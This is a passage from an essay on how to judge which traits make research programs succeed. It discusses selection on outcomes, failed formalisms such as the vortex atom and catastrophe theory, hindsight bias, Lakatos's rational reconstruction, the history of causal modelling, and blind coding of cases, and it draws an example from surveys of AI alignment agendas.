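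Geddes also re-examined Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions, which Skocpol based on France, Russia and China, with a few contrasting cases. One part of the theory is that military pressure from abroad helps start the crisis that leads to revolution. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries that had the class structure and independent villages Skocpol thought a revolution required. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within 20 years. Bolivia had a revolution in 1952 after a defeat in 1935, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

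Geddes thinks this casts doubt on the theory, but I put less weight on it than she does, because a cause does not have to produce its effect every time.

The failures are useful only when someone compares rates. In her table, a revolution followed one of the eight defeats, or 12.5 percent. Nine countries over about 165 years of independence make roughly 75 periods of 20 years, so the other two revolutions came in the roughly 67 periods without a defeat, a rate of about 3 percent. On these rough figures, defeat made a revolution about four times as likely. One revolution after eight defeats is far too little evidence to establish that, but the seven defeats without a revolution don't refute the theory either.

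### When successes are enough

Successes alone can test the claim that a trait is necessary for success, meaning that success never happens without it. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends studies that select cases by their outcome when the claim is about a necessary condition. To test such a claim, a researcher should collect successes and check whether each had the trait. A single success without it refutes the claim. Failures have no bearing on the claim, because it allows for failures both with and without the trait.

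Dion points out that several of the scholars whom Geddes criticized had made claims of this kind. Some of them called control over workers a prerequisite of growth, and repressive countries that stayed poor don't contradict that. Likewise, if Skocpol's claim is only that foreign pressure is necessary for a revolution, the seven defeats without a revolution are irrelevant, and the cases that could count against it are Mexico and Nicaragua. Dion also calculates that as few as five successes, all with the condition, may be enough to support such a claim, though it takes nearly 30 if the condition would be present nine times in ten anyway.

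One success without a trait is enough to refute the common claim that good work must have it. In the example of the 200 programs, the two successes without physicists show that a program can succeed without one. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, so a useful formalism doesn't have to begin with a practical aim.

A condition can be necessary for success and still not help a funder choose between programs. Dion's example is that presidential elections require oxygen. Every successful formalism probably had an author who was competent at algebra, but so did nearly every failure. Suppose 10 of 200 programs succeed, and all 10 successes and 180 of the 190 failures meet some condition. Funding only programs that meet it raises the chance of success from 5 percent to 10 in 190, or 5.3 percent. If only 40 of the failures met it, the chance would rise to 10 in 50, or 20 percent.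 So a funder can learn from the successes whether a condition might be necessary, but also needs the failures to learn whether it helps in choosing.

Dion also warns about how people find successful cases. Skocpol came to the French Revolution through a literature on political development in western Europe that already stressed crises of the state, so she was likely to find such a crisis there. The reader who answered Altair's critic selected for a trait more directly. He listed concepts because they grew out of first-principles thinking, so the fact that they all did is not evidence that such thinking leads to success.

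### Three formalisms that should have worked

People also make the opposite claim, that a theory with certain virtues is bound to succeed. A single failed theory with the same virtues refutes this, and some failed theories were very impressive.

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex ring (a closed loop of spinning fluid, like a smoke ring) would last forever in a fluid without friction. Nine years later William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, the fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. This one assumption explained why atoms are permanent and why all atoms of an element are alike. Different elements could be rings knotted in different ways, and the vibrations of the rings might account for the colours of light each element gives off. Maxwell admired the theory because everything in it was supposed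 to follow from the equations of the fluid, with no extra forces added to make it fit.

The vortex atom had a simple core, exact mathematics, tightly connected concepts and some of the best physicists in the world working on it. But nobody could show that the knotted rings were stable, calculate the spectrum of a real element or explain gravity, and Kelvin himself eventually lost faith in it. Its most valuable legacy was knot theory, a branch of mathematics that Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait helped to found by tabulating knots in the hope of explaining the elements.

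The psychologist Clark Hull, who worked at Yale, took Newton's *Principia* as his model for a theory of learning. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he laid down postulates and derived predictions from them that his colleagues could test on rats. At the centre was a product: the tendency to respond equals habit strength times drive, where drive is something like hunger. In the final version, from 1952, habit strength after N rewarded trials is

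H = 1 − 10^(−0.0305N).

Each trial therefore closes about 7 percent of the remaining gap between the present strength and the maximum of 1.

Unlike the vortex atom, Hull's theory was in constant contact with experiments. It was also popular. Hull's collaborator Kenneth Spence found that about 70 percent of the papers on learning and motivation in two leading American journals during the 1940s cited Hull. But the constants that Hull took from one experiment did not carry over well to others, and critics complained that he had never tied his main quantities firmly to anything measurable. Within about 20 years, few psychologists were working on the system. The idea that learning closes a fixed share of a gap survived in Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning, which researchers still use. In that model, the gap is the difference between what an animal expects and what it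 gets.

Catastrophe theory is a more recent case. The French mathematician René Thom wanted to classify the ways in which a gradual change in conditions can produce a sudden jump. Consider a system that settles wherever the quantity

V = x⁴ + ax² + bx

is at a local minimum, where x describes the system and a and b are conditions that change slowly. When 8a³ + 27b² is positive there is one such resting point, and when it is negative there are two. If a and b drift across the boundary, the resting point that the system occupies can vanish, and the system has to jump to the other. Thom's remarkable result was that with four or fewer conditions like a and b, there are only seven basic types of jump.

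The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman and others applied catastrophe theory to attacks by frightened dogs, stock market crashes and prison riots. A history of the theory that ended in 1976 would have been a success story about a deep, general theorem that was transforming several sciences. Over the next two years Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued that in many of these applications there was no good evidence that the dogs or the prisoners were minimizing anything like V, and that the modellers could choose variables freely enough to fit almost any jump. Enthusiasm collapsed soon afterwards. The theorem is still true, and physicists use it to describe the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool.

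These cases are enough to show that elegance, generality and a simple core do not guarantee success, even when very able people do the work. They can't show how common these virtues are among failures, because the cases were chosen for having them. They are also unusual failures, remembered partly because all three had famous founders and left something useful.

### Pairing each success with a failure

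A fairer approach is to choose the failures by a rule that ignores the traits. In Project SAPPHO, Roy Rothwell and colleagues at the University of Sussex (1974) paired commercially successful innovations with unsuccessful ones that had aimed at the same market. Of the 43 pairs, 22 came from the chemical industry and 21 from scientific instruments. An innovation counted as a failure if it never won a worthwhile market or made a profit, even if it worked. The researchers interviewed people at the companies and assessed whether the success in each pair scored higher than, lower than or the same as the failure on about a hundred measures.

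The clearest difference was that the successful innovators understood users' needs better. They also put more effort into marketing, did the development work more efficiently though not necessarily faster, and made better use of outside scientific advice on the specific problem. The people in charge were more senior. Company size did not reliably separate the successes from the failures.

A list of successes could not have produced this result, because it doesn't show which traits the failures shared. Comparing pairs removes those traits. If every company in the study had employed brilliant chemists, a list of successes would have made brilliant chemists look like a cause of success, while SAPPHO's comparison would have shown no difference. Pairs can also give a rough idea of how much a trait matters. If only the success had some trait in 20 pairs, and only the failure had it in 5, the ratio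 suggests that the trait multiplies the odds of success by four.

The method has limits, though. Rothwell and colleagues chose equal numbers of successes and failures, so their study can't show how often innovations succeed. And since both innovations in a pair were aimed at the same market, it can't show whether that market was a good choice. Likewise, comparing research programs on the same problem couldn't show which problems are worth working on. It is also easy to choose cases first and pair them afterwards. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, observes that political scientists commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison later.

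The result about users' needs is the one I trust least, even though it is the most famous.

The interviewers knew which products had sold, and a company whose product sold will almost always seem to have understood its customers. A funder would need to measure that understanding before the launch.

### Following promising findings forward

Another way to avoid choosing cases by outcome is to start with everything that looked promising at some date and see what became of it. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis (2003) did this for medicine. They searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles whose authors clearly claimed that their discovery could lead to a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. They then checked what had happened to those discoveries by October 2002.

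Of the 101 discoveries, 27 had led to at least one published randomized trial, and 19 of these had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those widely. So the success rate was 27, 19, 5 or 1 percent, depending on the definition of success, a difficulty that earlier studies of research also faced. But Comroe and Dripps could not have calculated any success rate for heart and lung medicine, because they had picked every article for its contribution to a success.

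The researchers could also test which traits predicted clinical development. The strongest predictor was having an author who worked in industry, which was associated with roughly eight times faster progress. That may be because companies have the money and skill to run trials, or because they are good at picking discoveries that would have worked anyway. A funder can use the trait to predict success in either case, but adding an industrial partner would help only if the first explanation is true. Discoveries that had not reached a human study within 10 years rarely did so later, which is useful for setting deadlines.

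This group of articles leaves out discoveries that appeared in lesser journals and ones whose importance nobody recognized at the time. Twenty years may also be too short to judge some of the articles it includes. Still, each article qualified for the group before its outcome was known, unlike the theories on a list of famous ones.

### Where to look for the missing programs

Historians can build similar groups for other kinds of research from lists made before the results were known. Grant records are an obvious place to start. For example, the early annual reports of the US National Science Foundation list its research grants, including many for projects that are now forgotten. A historian could take every grant in one field and year, note each project's traits from its proposal, and only then look up what it achieved.

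A list of funded grants leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected, which can distort how useful a trait appears. If reviewers prefer simple theories, they may fund a complicated one only when its author is outstanding. The complicated projects on the list will then do unusually well, and simplicity will look less helpful than it is.

Old conference proceedings are better for formalisms, because they often include several attempts at the same concept. At a London symposium on information theory in September 1950, two years after Shannon published his theory, the British physicist Donald MacKay distinguished several quantities that people were calling information. One was Shannon's. Another, based on Dennis Gabor's work, counted the independent features that a signal could have, and a third measured the weight of evidence behind a description. Shannon's became the standard meaning, though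 engineers still use Gabor's elementary signals to analyse images. A historian can find rival formalisms there from the same years, by people of comparable ability, which is close to a ready-made SAPPHO pair.

### The surveys of alignment agendas

Alignment is too young to have old proceedings of this kind, but it has had an annual survey since 2023. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, included any agenda that Gavin had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. He remarked that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. If so, there should be plenty of failed agendas to find.

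The next two editions allow a count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has 15 entries under "Theory", which is the closest thing in it to a list of formal agendas, though a few of them involve little mathematics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. Comparing the names, people and descriptions gives this result:

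| Status in the 2025 edition | Number | Entries in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3 | The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of intelligent agents); behaviour alignment theory (proofs about how powerful AIs would tend to act); natural abstractions (Wentworth's field) |
| New name, same line of work | 1 | Formal heuristic arguments about neural networks, from the research group ARC |
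| People or subject now under another entry | 8 | Dovetail (Altair's group); optimization; hierarchical agency; causal incentives; two groups that study cooperation, CLR and FOCAL; pluralistic alignment; alternatives to utility theory |
| No entry | 3 | Question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI; descendants of shard theory; boundaries |

QACI was a plan to define an AI's goal by what a person would have answered in hypothetical circumstances. Shard theory is an account of how training gives a learner its values. The work on boundaries tried to formalize the separation between an agent and its surroundings.

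None of the 15 formal agendas is in Arb Research's "Graveyard", a list of agendas known to be inactive, so it would be wrong to conclude that three programs failed. The only two entries in the 2025 Graveyard are a project on the science of evaluations and about half of the work at Meta's FAIR laboratory. Depending on what counts as an ending, anywhere from none to 12 of the 15 agendas ended in a single year.

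Much of the change comes from how people compiled the list. Arb Research reports that it organized the 2025 edition around types of solution and relied less on "charisma", which would explain why small groups with well-known leaders lost their separate entries. It also searched more thoroughly, collecting about 800 links compared with 300 the year before. *Methodology*, a page accompanying the 2025 edition, defines an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and states that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

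The comments on the 2024 edition show how easily an active program can drop off the list. Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, pointed out that he had been in the 2023 edition but not the new one, although he had just posted an update on his research. The editors restored his entry, and in 2025 he appears under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Another commenter objected that the list treated OpenAI's Superalignment work as continuing after the company had dissolved the team. One of the editors replied that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere. Whether a historian would record an ending there depends on whether they count teams or ideas.

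The surveys also miss the programs that are hardest to recover later. The 2024 edition excludes exploratory research without a manifesto, and Arb Research admits that it mostly captures work that people can already write papers about. An agenda that three people tried for six months and abandoned may never appear in any edition.

We can't yet tell from the lists which traits help a formal agenda succeed, because nearly all the entries are unresolved and a year is a very short time. The lists could become valuable in ten or twenty years, since the editors chose the entries without knowing how they would turn out. For that to work, someone needs to save a dated copy of each edition and record the traits of every agenda now. When an entry disappears, someone also needs to ask the people behind it whether they solved the problem, ran out of money, moved to another project or decided the idea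 was wrong.

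## Reading the histories without the benefit of the outcome

Someone who has gathered failures as well as successes still has to read each program's history and decide which traits it had. Most of the people who wrote those histories already knew how the program ended, and so does the reader. This causes two distortions. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. The other is rational reconstruction, the practice of rewriting a history so that events follow a logical order, even if they happened in a different one.

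### The war with the Gurkhas

In 1814 the British in India went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about the campaign and asked them to judge from its facts how likely each of four endings had been. He told some students nothing about the ending and told each of the others that a particular one had happened. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 article).

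Most of the endings Fischhoff supplied were false, but students who were told them still judged them more likely. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that ending at 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among students who were told no ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

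The outcome the students had heard also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had heard of a British victory rated this fact 5.8, and those who had heard of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. People do much the same when they look for traits in a research program. A founder's indifference to experiments looks like independence of mind if the program succeeded, and like the reason for its failure if it didn't.

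Some of this could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge should raise their chances from 2 in 4 to 3 in 5. But a judge who has only learned from the outcome should be able to set it aside on request, and the students couldn't. When Fischhoff asked 80 others to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, they still rated its probability 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed what people who did not know the ending would say, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

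The effect was also larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. If the same is true of research, people will misread the early years of a success most when hardly anyone expected it.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias again, but the atlas records the other two as failures. In one of those, from 2025, the researchers concluded that the original has low replicability. Many other studies over fifty years have found hindsight bias in other settings, so these failures are not a good reason to think it doesn't exist. But 10.8 points is not a constant that can be subtracted from a historian's judgment.

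In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff did a similar study of scientific results. Their participants read about experiments and judged how likely repeat trials were to give the same result. Those who knew what the first trial had found were more confident than those who considered the same finding only as a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of the study's first experiment, which succeeded with 608 participants. The two groups' averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the result will give a higher figure than a random person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time.

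Slovic and Fischhoff also found that hindsight bias shrank when they made people consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. Warning people about the bias, or asking them to think harder, has done very little to reduce it. So a historian of a successful program should write down a plausible account of how it could have failed before deciding which of its traits mattered. This won't remove the bias, but it takes an afternoon and works better than resolving to be objective.

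### Lakatos's footnotes

In a 1971 essay collected in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argues that historians of science cannot avoid some rewriting, and he proposes to do it openly. Nobody can write a history of science, he argues, without some idea of what good science is, which he calls a methodology. A historian who thinks that science grows by piling up facts will look for discoveries, while one who thinks that it grows by refuting theories will look for decisive experiments. Lakatos says the historian should use a methodology to write an "internal history" of everything that it makes reasonable, and leave the rest to an "external history" of psychology and social conditions. One way to show where the internal history differs from what happened, he suggests, is to tell it in the main text and use footnotes to say how actual history "misbehaved".

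Lakatos's treatment of William Prout shows how this can distort a trait. Prout, an English physician, proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, with an atomic weight of about 35.5, seemed to contradict him. In Lakatos's main text, Prout knows this figure and stands by his theory anyway. According to Schindler's *Beyond footnotes*, the real Prout never knew it and believed the weight was 36, as Lakatos admits in a footnote. Physicists later found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so there was considerable truth in Prout's idea. Anyone reading only the main text would wrongly conclude that the founder of a successful program had the nerve to defend it against contrary measurements.

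Lakatos also includes electron spin in Niels Bohr's 1913 program because it fits naturally into the program's outline, though he says Bohr may not have thought of it then. He accepts that people can often judge only with hindsight what a program contained, as well as whether it succeeded. Using hindsight this way is harmless when explaining the logic of a theory, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a funder could have seen in 1913.

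Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, called the result "philosophy fabricating examples". Dimitrakos, in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, finds two objections in Kuhn's reply. First, if a methodology supplies all the criteria by which a historian selects and interprets the facts, those facts can never count against it. Second, if supporters of another methodology don't accept the selection, they have no reason to accept the conclusion. Kuhn wanted historians to learn the science of a period from its own textbooks and journals, and to leave the philosophical questions until they had finished the story. He admitted that nobody can entirely forget what came later, but thought historians should try.

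Lakatos later called his footnotes an unsuccessful joke, but Schindler finds a better idea in the same essay, that methodologies should be compared by how much of the history each can explain as reasonable. For example, astronomers discovered in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, but physicists kept the theory for another 56 years, until Einstein had a better one. A philosopher who thinks scientists should drop a refuted theory has to call them all irrational. Lakatos can say they were right to keep a program that was still producing new results, so his methodology does better on this point. Kuhn agreed that the better histories often make sense of more of the evidence.

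But a very permissive methodology will always win such a count, because if scientists are right to do whatever they do, then all of history is reasonable. Lakatos avoids this by also requiring a methodology to anticipate facts that its predecessors did not, though Schindler finds him vague about what counts as anticipating a fact. Traits have a similar problem. "Bold but disciplined" fits nearly every successful program, and a historian could fit it to most of the failures too.

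Kuhn also demanded criteria that people could use at the time to tell whether a program was progressing or degenerating. Lakatos replied that he had given them. A program is progressing if it keeps predicting new facts, and degenerating if it only explains facts after others have found them. A degenerating program can recover, so Lakatos thought a scientist could reasonably stay with one as long as they admitted its poor record. However, he said that research foundations should refuse to fund it. A funder could use this rule, but Lakatos did not test how often it would have picked the right programs.

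### The experiment that Einstein was supposed to be explaining

Textbooks used to tell a simple story about special relativity. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They found none, and in 1905 Einstein explained why. The obvious lesson of this story is that great theories begin with an experimental result that nobody can explain.

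In 1969 the physicist and historian Gerald Holton compared this story with the documents. Einstein's 1905 paper does not name Michelson or Morley. It opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one past the other produces the same current, but physicists of the time explained the current differently depending on which one moved. Einstein found this intolerable. He mentions unsuccessful attempts to detect the Earth's motion only after this example, and in passing. In a 1954 letter he wrote that Michelson's result had not influenced him much, and that he could not even remember whether he had known of it in 1905.

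Holton's argument badly weakens the textbook story, but a letter written half a century later also reflects hindsight. In a letter from 1899, published in the 1980s, Einstein says he has read a paper by Wilhelm Wien on motion through the ether that discusses the Michelson–Morley experiment. So he had very probably read about the experiment, although nothing suggests that it prompted his work. A historian who relied on the textbooks would wrongly code the theory as a response to one experiment, and one who relied on Einstein's later recollection might wrongly code it as independent of experiments altogether.

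### Causal modelling in the order it happened

In a post, MIRI described the study of causality as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. A cartoon in the post showed a figure for each stage, and readers tried to identify them. The philosopher was Patrick Suppes. One reader had guessed the geneticist Sewall Wright, but withdrew the guess in the comments, noting that Wright had correctly solved the linear case and so belonged with the mathematicians and engineers. The dates support the reader, since Wright had published his method by 1921 and Suppes published his theory of causality in 1970.

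Wright worked on animal breeding at the US Department of Agriculture. He wanted to know how much weight a guinea pig gains from each extra day in the womb. Newborns that had stayed a day longer were 5.66 grams heavier on average. But guinea pigs in small litters stay longer and also grow faster, so some of the difference came from litter size. Wright drew arrows from causes to effects, gave each arrow a number, and calculated that the extra day itself added only 3.34 grams.

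A simplified version of his diagram has three arrows. Litter size affects time in the womb with strength b and birth weight with strength c, and time in the womb affects birth weight with strength a. If all three quantities are measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two of them is the sum over the paths that connect them, multiplying the numbers along each path:

- time and litter size: r₁ = b
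- weight and litter size: r₂ = c + ab
- time and weight: r₃ = a + bc

Solving these gives a = (r₃ − r₁r₂) / (1 − r₁²), so anyone who has the three correlations and trusts the diagram can calculate the effect of time alone. The diagram has to come from what the researcher already knows about causes. Wright was clear that his method combined this knowledge with the correlations and did not deduce causes from them.

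In 1922 Henry Niles attacked Wright's path analysis in the journal *Genetics*, arguing that causation is just perfect correlation and that Wright's arrows therefore added nothing. Animal breeders kept using the method, but most statisticians ignored it for decades.

Economists took a partly separate route. Wright's father Philip, an economist, wanted to know how a tariff would affect trade in vegetable and animal oils. He couldn't work this out from prices and quantities alone, because supply and demand both affect them. In a 1928 book, he used factors that shift only one of the two, such as weather that ruins a crop without changing demand for it. Economists now call this method instrumental variables. In the 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave systems of economic equations a probabilistic basis, so that economists could use them to ask what would happen if a government changed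 a policy. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold described how to represent an intervention by deleting the equation that normally determines a quantity and setting the quantity by hand. Much of Pearl's later mathematics of intervention builds on this step.

By the early 1970s social scientists were drawing their own path diagrams, and the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog had written software, LISREL, that estimated the numbers on the arrows. This engineering came some twenty years before the breakthrough that was supposed to make it possible, though LISREL's users had to supply the diagram.

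Pearl came to the subject from computer science. Around 1980, engineers were building expert systems, programs that gave advice on matters such as medical diagnosis, and most of them handled uncertainty with improvised rules. Proper probability seemed out of the question because it required too many numbers. A full description of 20 yes-or-no variables needs 2²⁰ − 1 of them, which is more than a million. Pearl drew the variables as a network in which each one depends directly on only a few others:

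P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Judea Pearl published methods for calculating with networks of probabilities from 1982 and named them Bayesian networks in 1985. Such a network can describe 20 yes-or-no variables with 80 numbers if no variable has more than two parents. His 1988 book on these networks treats causation mainly as a convenient way to organize probabilities. In the preface to *Causality* (2000), he wrote that he had come to see causal relations as more fundamental than probabilities. The philosophical position in the finished theory was therefore partly a result of the work, not its starting point.

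Philosophers did play a direct part in the last step, finding the diagram from data. Clark Glymour, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who worked in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, had a program called TETRAD running in the 1980s. It relied on patterns in correlations, including one that the psychologist Charles Spearman had used early in the twentieth century. If four test scores have a single common cause that affects them with strengths a, b, c and d, the correlation between the first two is ab and between the last two is cd. The product of these two correlations is abcd, and it is the same however the four scores are split into pairs. If the products differ, one common cause can't be the whole explanation.

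Around 1990 Pearl's group and the Carnegie Mellon group both published more general methods. These use the fact that independent causes of the same effect become related once someone looks only at cases where the effect occurred. Flat batteries and empty tanks may be unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely. Two effects of one cause, by contrast, are related until someone holds the cause fixed. A computer can search for these patterns and sometimes work out which way an arrow points.

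The search depends on assumptions, including that separate effects do not happen to cancel. If one variable raises another directly by 0.30 and lowers it through a third by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the two are uncorrelated, and the search will probably miss a real cause. In 1996 Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman argued that the methods' conclusions came mostly from the assumptions and that the methods had no convincing successes on real data. Seventy-five years after Wright published his method, people who knew the field well still disagreed about whether part of it worked.

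These are the traits that someone might take from the story, checked against four lines of work:

| Trait | Wright | Haavelmo | Pearl | Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a philosophical question about causation | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Began with a practical problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Set out to find causes from data alone | No | No | Not at first | Yes |
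| Had a simple core | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual story, in which philosophy came first, then theorems, then software, is about right for the narrow problem of finding a causal diagram without an experiment. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach published an analysis of how a common cause explains a correlation in 1956, the general theorems came around 1990, and much of today's software followed, although the TETRAD program came before the most general results. The story is wrong for causal modelling as a whole, because people studying guinea pigs and tariffs or building expert systems developed much of the mathematics, and some of the best-known philosophy came later.

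Starting from a practical problem and having a simple core both hold up better in the comparison than starting from philosophy. The simple core is weak evidence, since the vortex atom had one too and failed. The practical problem is more interesting, but the idea came from this case, so it needs to be tested on others. Treating these people as one program is also easy only in hindsight. Pearl did not begin from Wright's diagrams, and nobody in 1928 could have told a funder that work on oil tariffs and guinea pigs would become part of the early history of artificial intelligence.

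### Pitt's dilemma and an attempt to escape it

In 2001 the philosopher Joseph Pitt stated the general difficulty as a dilemma. A case chosen because it fits a thesis does little to support it. But an author who starts from the case instead cannot reasonably generalize from one case "or even two or three".

Causal modelling is only one case, and anyone who wants to challenge a neat account would be tempted to choose it. It is enough to refute the claim that formalisms always begin in philosophy, but not to show how often they begin with a practical problem.

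Schindler thinks philosophers cope better than Pitt allows. Reviewers and rivals catch biased accounts, and historical evidence sometimes settles disputes. For example, Stathis Psillos argued that physicists who believed heat was a fluid, caloric, had not relied on the fluid's existence in their successful predictions. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford went back to the history and showed that they had. But philosophers have also used Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery of the cause of childbed fever to illustrate at least three different accounts of scientific reasoning. Schindler takes this as progress, since each author had to explain more of the record than the last. Even so, a funder who wants to copy Semmelweis's method still has to decide which account of it is right.

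Critics are also much better at catching a false statement about a case than at noticing the cases an author left out. A reviewer can check whether Prout knew the weight of chlorine, but will seldom ask how many forgotten chemists also had bold ideas about atomic weights.

Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan had already tried a more systematic approach in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988). They and their colleagues collected claims about scientific change from Kuhn, Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and Larry Laudan, and restated them in neutral language. They replaced "paradigm" and "research programme" with "guiding assumptions", for example, so that a single episode could be used to test several theories. Then they commissioned historians and philosophers to test some of these claims on more than a dozen episodes, including the chemical revolution, Ampère's electrodynamics, Brownian motion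 and plate tectonics.

Several famous claims did badly, including the claims that scientists judge guiding assumptions mainly by their success at predicting new phenomena and that a field changes its assumptions abruptly and completely. In the chemical revolution, for instance, French chemists adopted Lavoisier's system one at a time over several years.

Stating the claims first is an improvement, because the authors could not adjust a claim to suit their case, and it answers part of Pitt's first complaint. But the cases were not a random sample, and most were well-known episodes, so a tally of cases for and against a claim doesn't show how often the claim holds. The authors also knew how each episode had ended. Jutta Schickore later objected to using history as a test at all, because philosophical concepts already shape how a historian describes an episode, and because understanding usually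 comes from revising the concepts and the description together. That is a fair account of how good historians work, but it is less of an objection to checking whether a proposal from 1920 mentions a practical problem.

The project is also of limited use for choosing between research programs, because it mostly tested claims about how scientists behave, and only a few of these concern what makes a program succeed. A funder could still use the same design.

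### Coding a program as it looked at the time

The first step is to choose a date for each program, before its outcome was clear, and use only sources from before that date to decide which traits it had. For path analysis the date might be 1925, which includes Wright's papers and Niles's attack but excludes Pearl's praise of Wright. Letters, notebooks, grant proposals and referees' reports are better than published papers, because scientists usually leave their false starts out of a paper. A historian can use later memoirs to find these documents, but shouldn't use them to decide what the documents contained.

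Researchers also have to define the traits before anyone reads the files. "Has a simple core" is too loose a definition. "States its main assumptions in five equations or fewer" is crude and may miss what people admire about simple theories, but two people can apply it as strictly to a failure as to a success.

Then someone who is not coding should remove names and any hints of the outcome, so that the coders do not know whether the program succeeded. This works for forgotten grants and obscure formalisms, but not for Shannon or Einstein, whom most qualified coders would recognize within a page. Coders should therefore note which programs they recognized, so that the historian can check whether leaving those out changes the result.

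Historians can test the remaining traits by using false endings, as Fischhoff did. A historian can give several coders the same file, tell half of them that the program succeeded and half that it failed, and compare their answers. If the coders who were told it succeeded find a simple core more often, the trait as defined depends on hindsight, and the historian should tighten the definition or drop the trait. The coders should agree beforehand that some of the outcomes they hear may be false.

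At least two people should code every program separately. Suppose that they judge 40 programs and agree on 32, or 80 percent. That sounds good, but if each of them finds the trait in 28 of the 40, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

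This is only moderate agreement. The eight disagreements are worth reading closely, because such disagreements often come from a vague definition. Coders can also agree because they share a bias, which is another reason to hide the outcomes from them.

Finally, the historian should record the doubts that informed people expressed before the cut-off date, for both successes and failures. People remember the critics of a failed program because they were right, but forget the critics of a successful one, so good programs seem to have had an easy start. Niles had read the papers on path analysis and was confident in his complaint about it, and a funder in 1922 could not have used the method's success over the next seventy years to dismiss him. If the successes in a collection drew as many serious objections as the failures, a lack of objections is not a good reason to fund a program.

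## Testing traits when there are only a few cases

After carefully coding the cases, a historian has a table of programs, traits and outcomes. For formalisms, the table often has only five or ten rows, but the historian could list an almost unlimited number of traits for each program. Some traits will match the outcomes by coincidence, and we can estimate how many with simple arithmetic. The next few calculations use invented data.

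### Traits that successes share by chance

Suppose a historian lists 100 traits that have nothing to do with success, each found in half of all programs. The chance that five successful programs all have a particular trait is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so all five should share about three of the traits. If each trait is found in 80 percent of programs, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, and all five should share about 33 of the traits.

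Real lists of traits are probably closer to the 80 percent case, because much of what people notice about great theorists is also true of ordinary ones. Nearly everyone who spends years on a theory is persistent, knows the earlier work and is willing to simplify.

People can, in effect, test 100 traits without writing them down. Someone who reads five biographies and notices that all the founders came from outside the field would have noticed just as quickly if they had all been young or had all worked alone. Every trait the reader would have noticed if the founders had shared it counts as one the reader tested.

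More successes help, though much less for common traits. With ten successes, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.1 if half of all programs have each trait, but it is still 11 if 80 percent do. A historian can also find traits in one set of successes and test them on others held out for that purpose. In the 80 percent case, each holdout success removes about a fifth of the remaining accidental traits. Starting from 33 such traits, the historian would need 16 holdouts to expect fewer than one to remain. Added to the original five, that makes 21 successful formalisms, which hardly any field has.

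Now suppose that the historian named a single trait in advance, so that there was no search, and found it in five successes out of five. If a share p of all successes have the trait, the chance of this result is p⁵. It drops below 5 percent when p is less than

0.05^(1/5) = 0.55.

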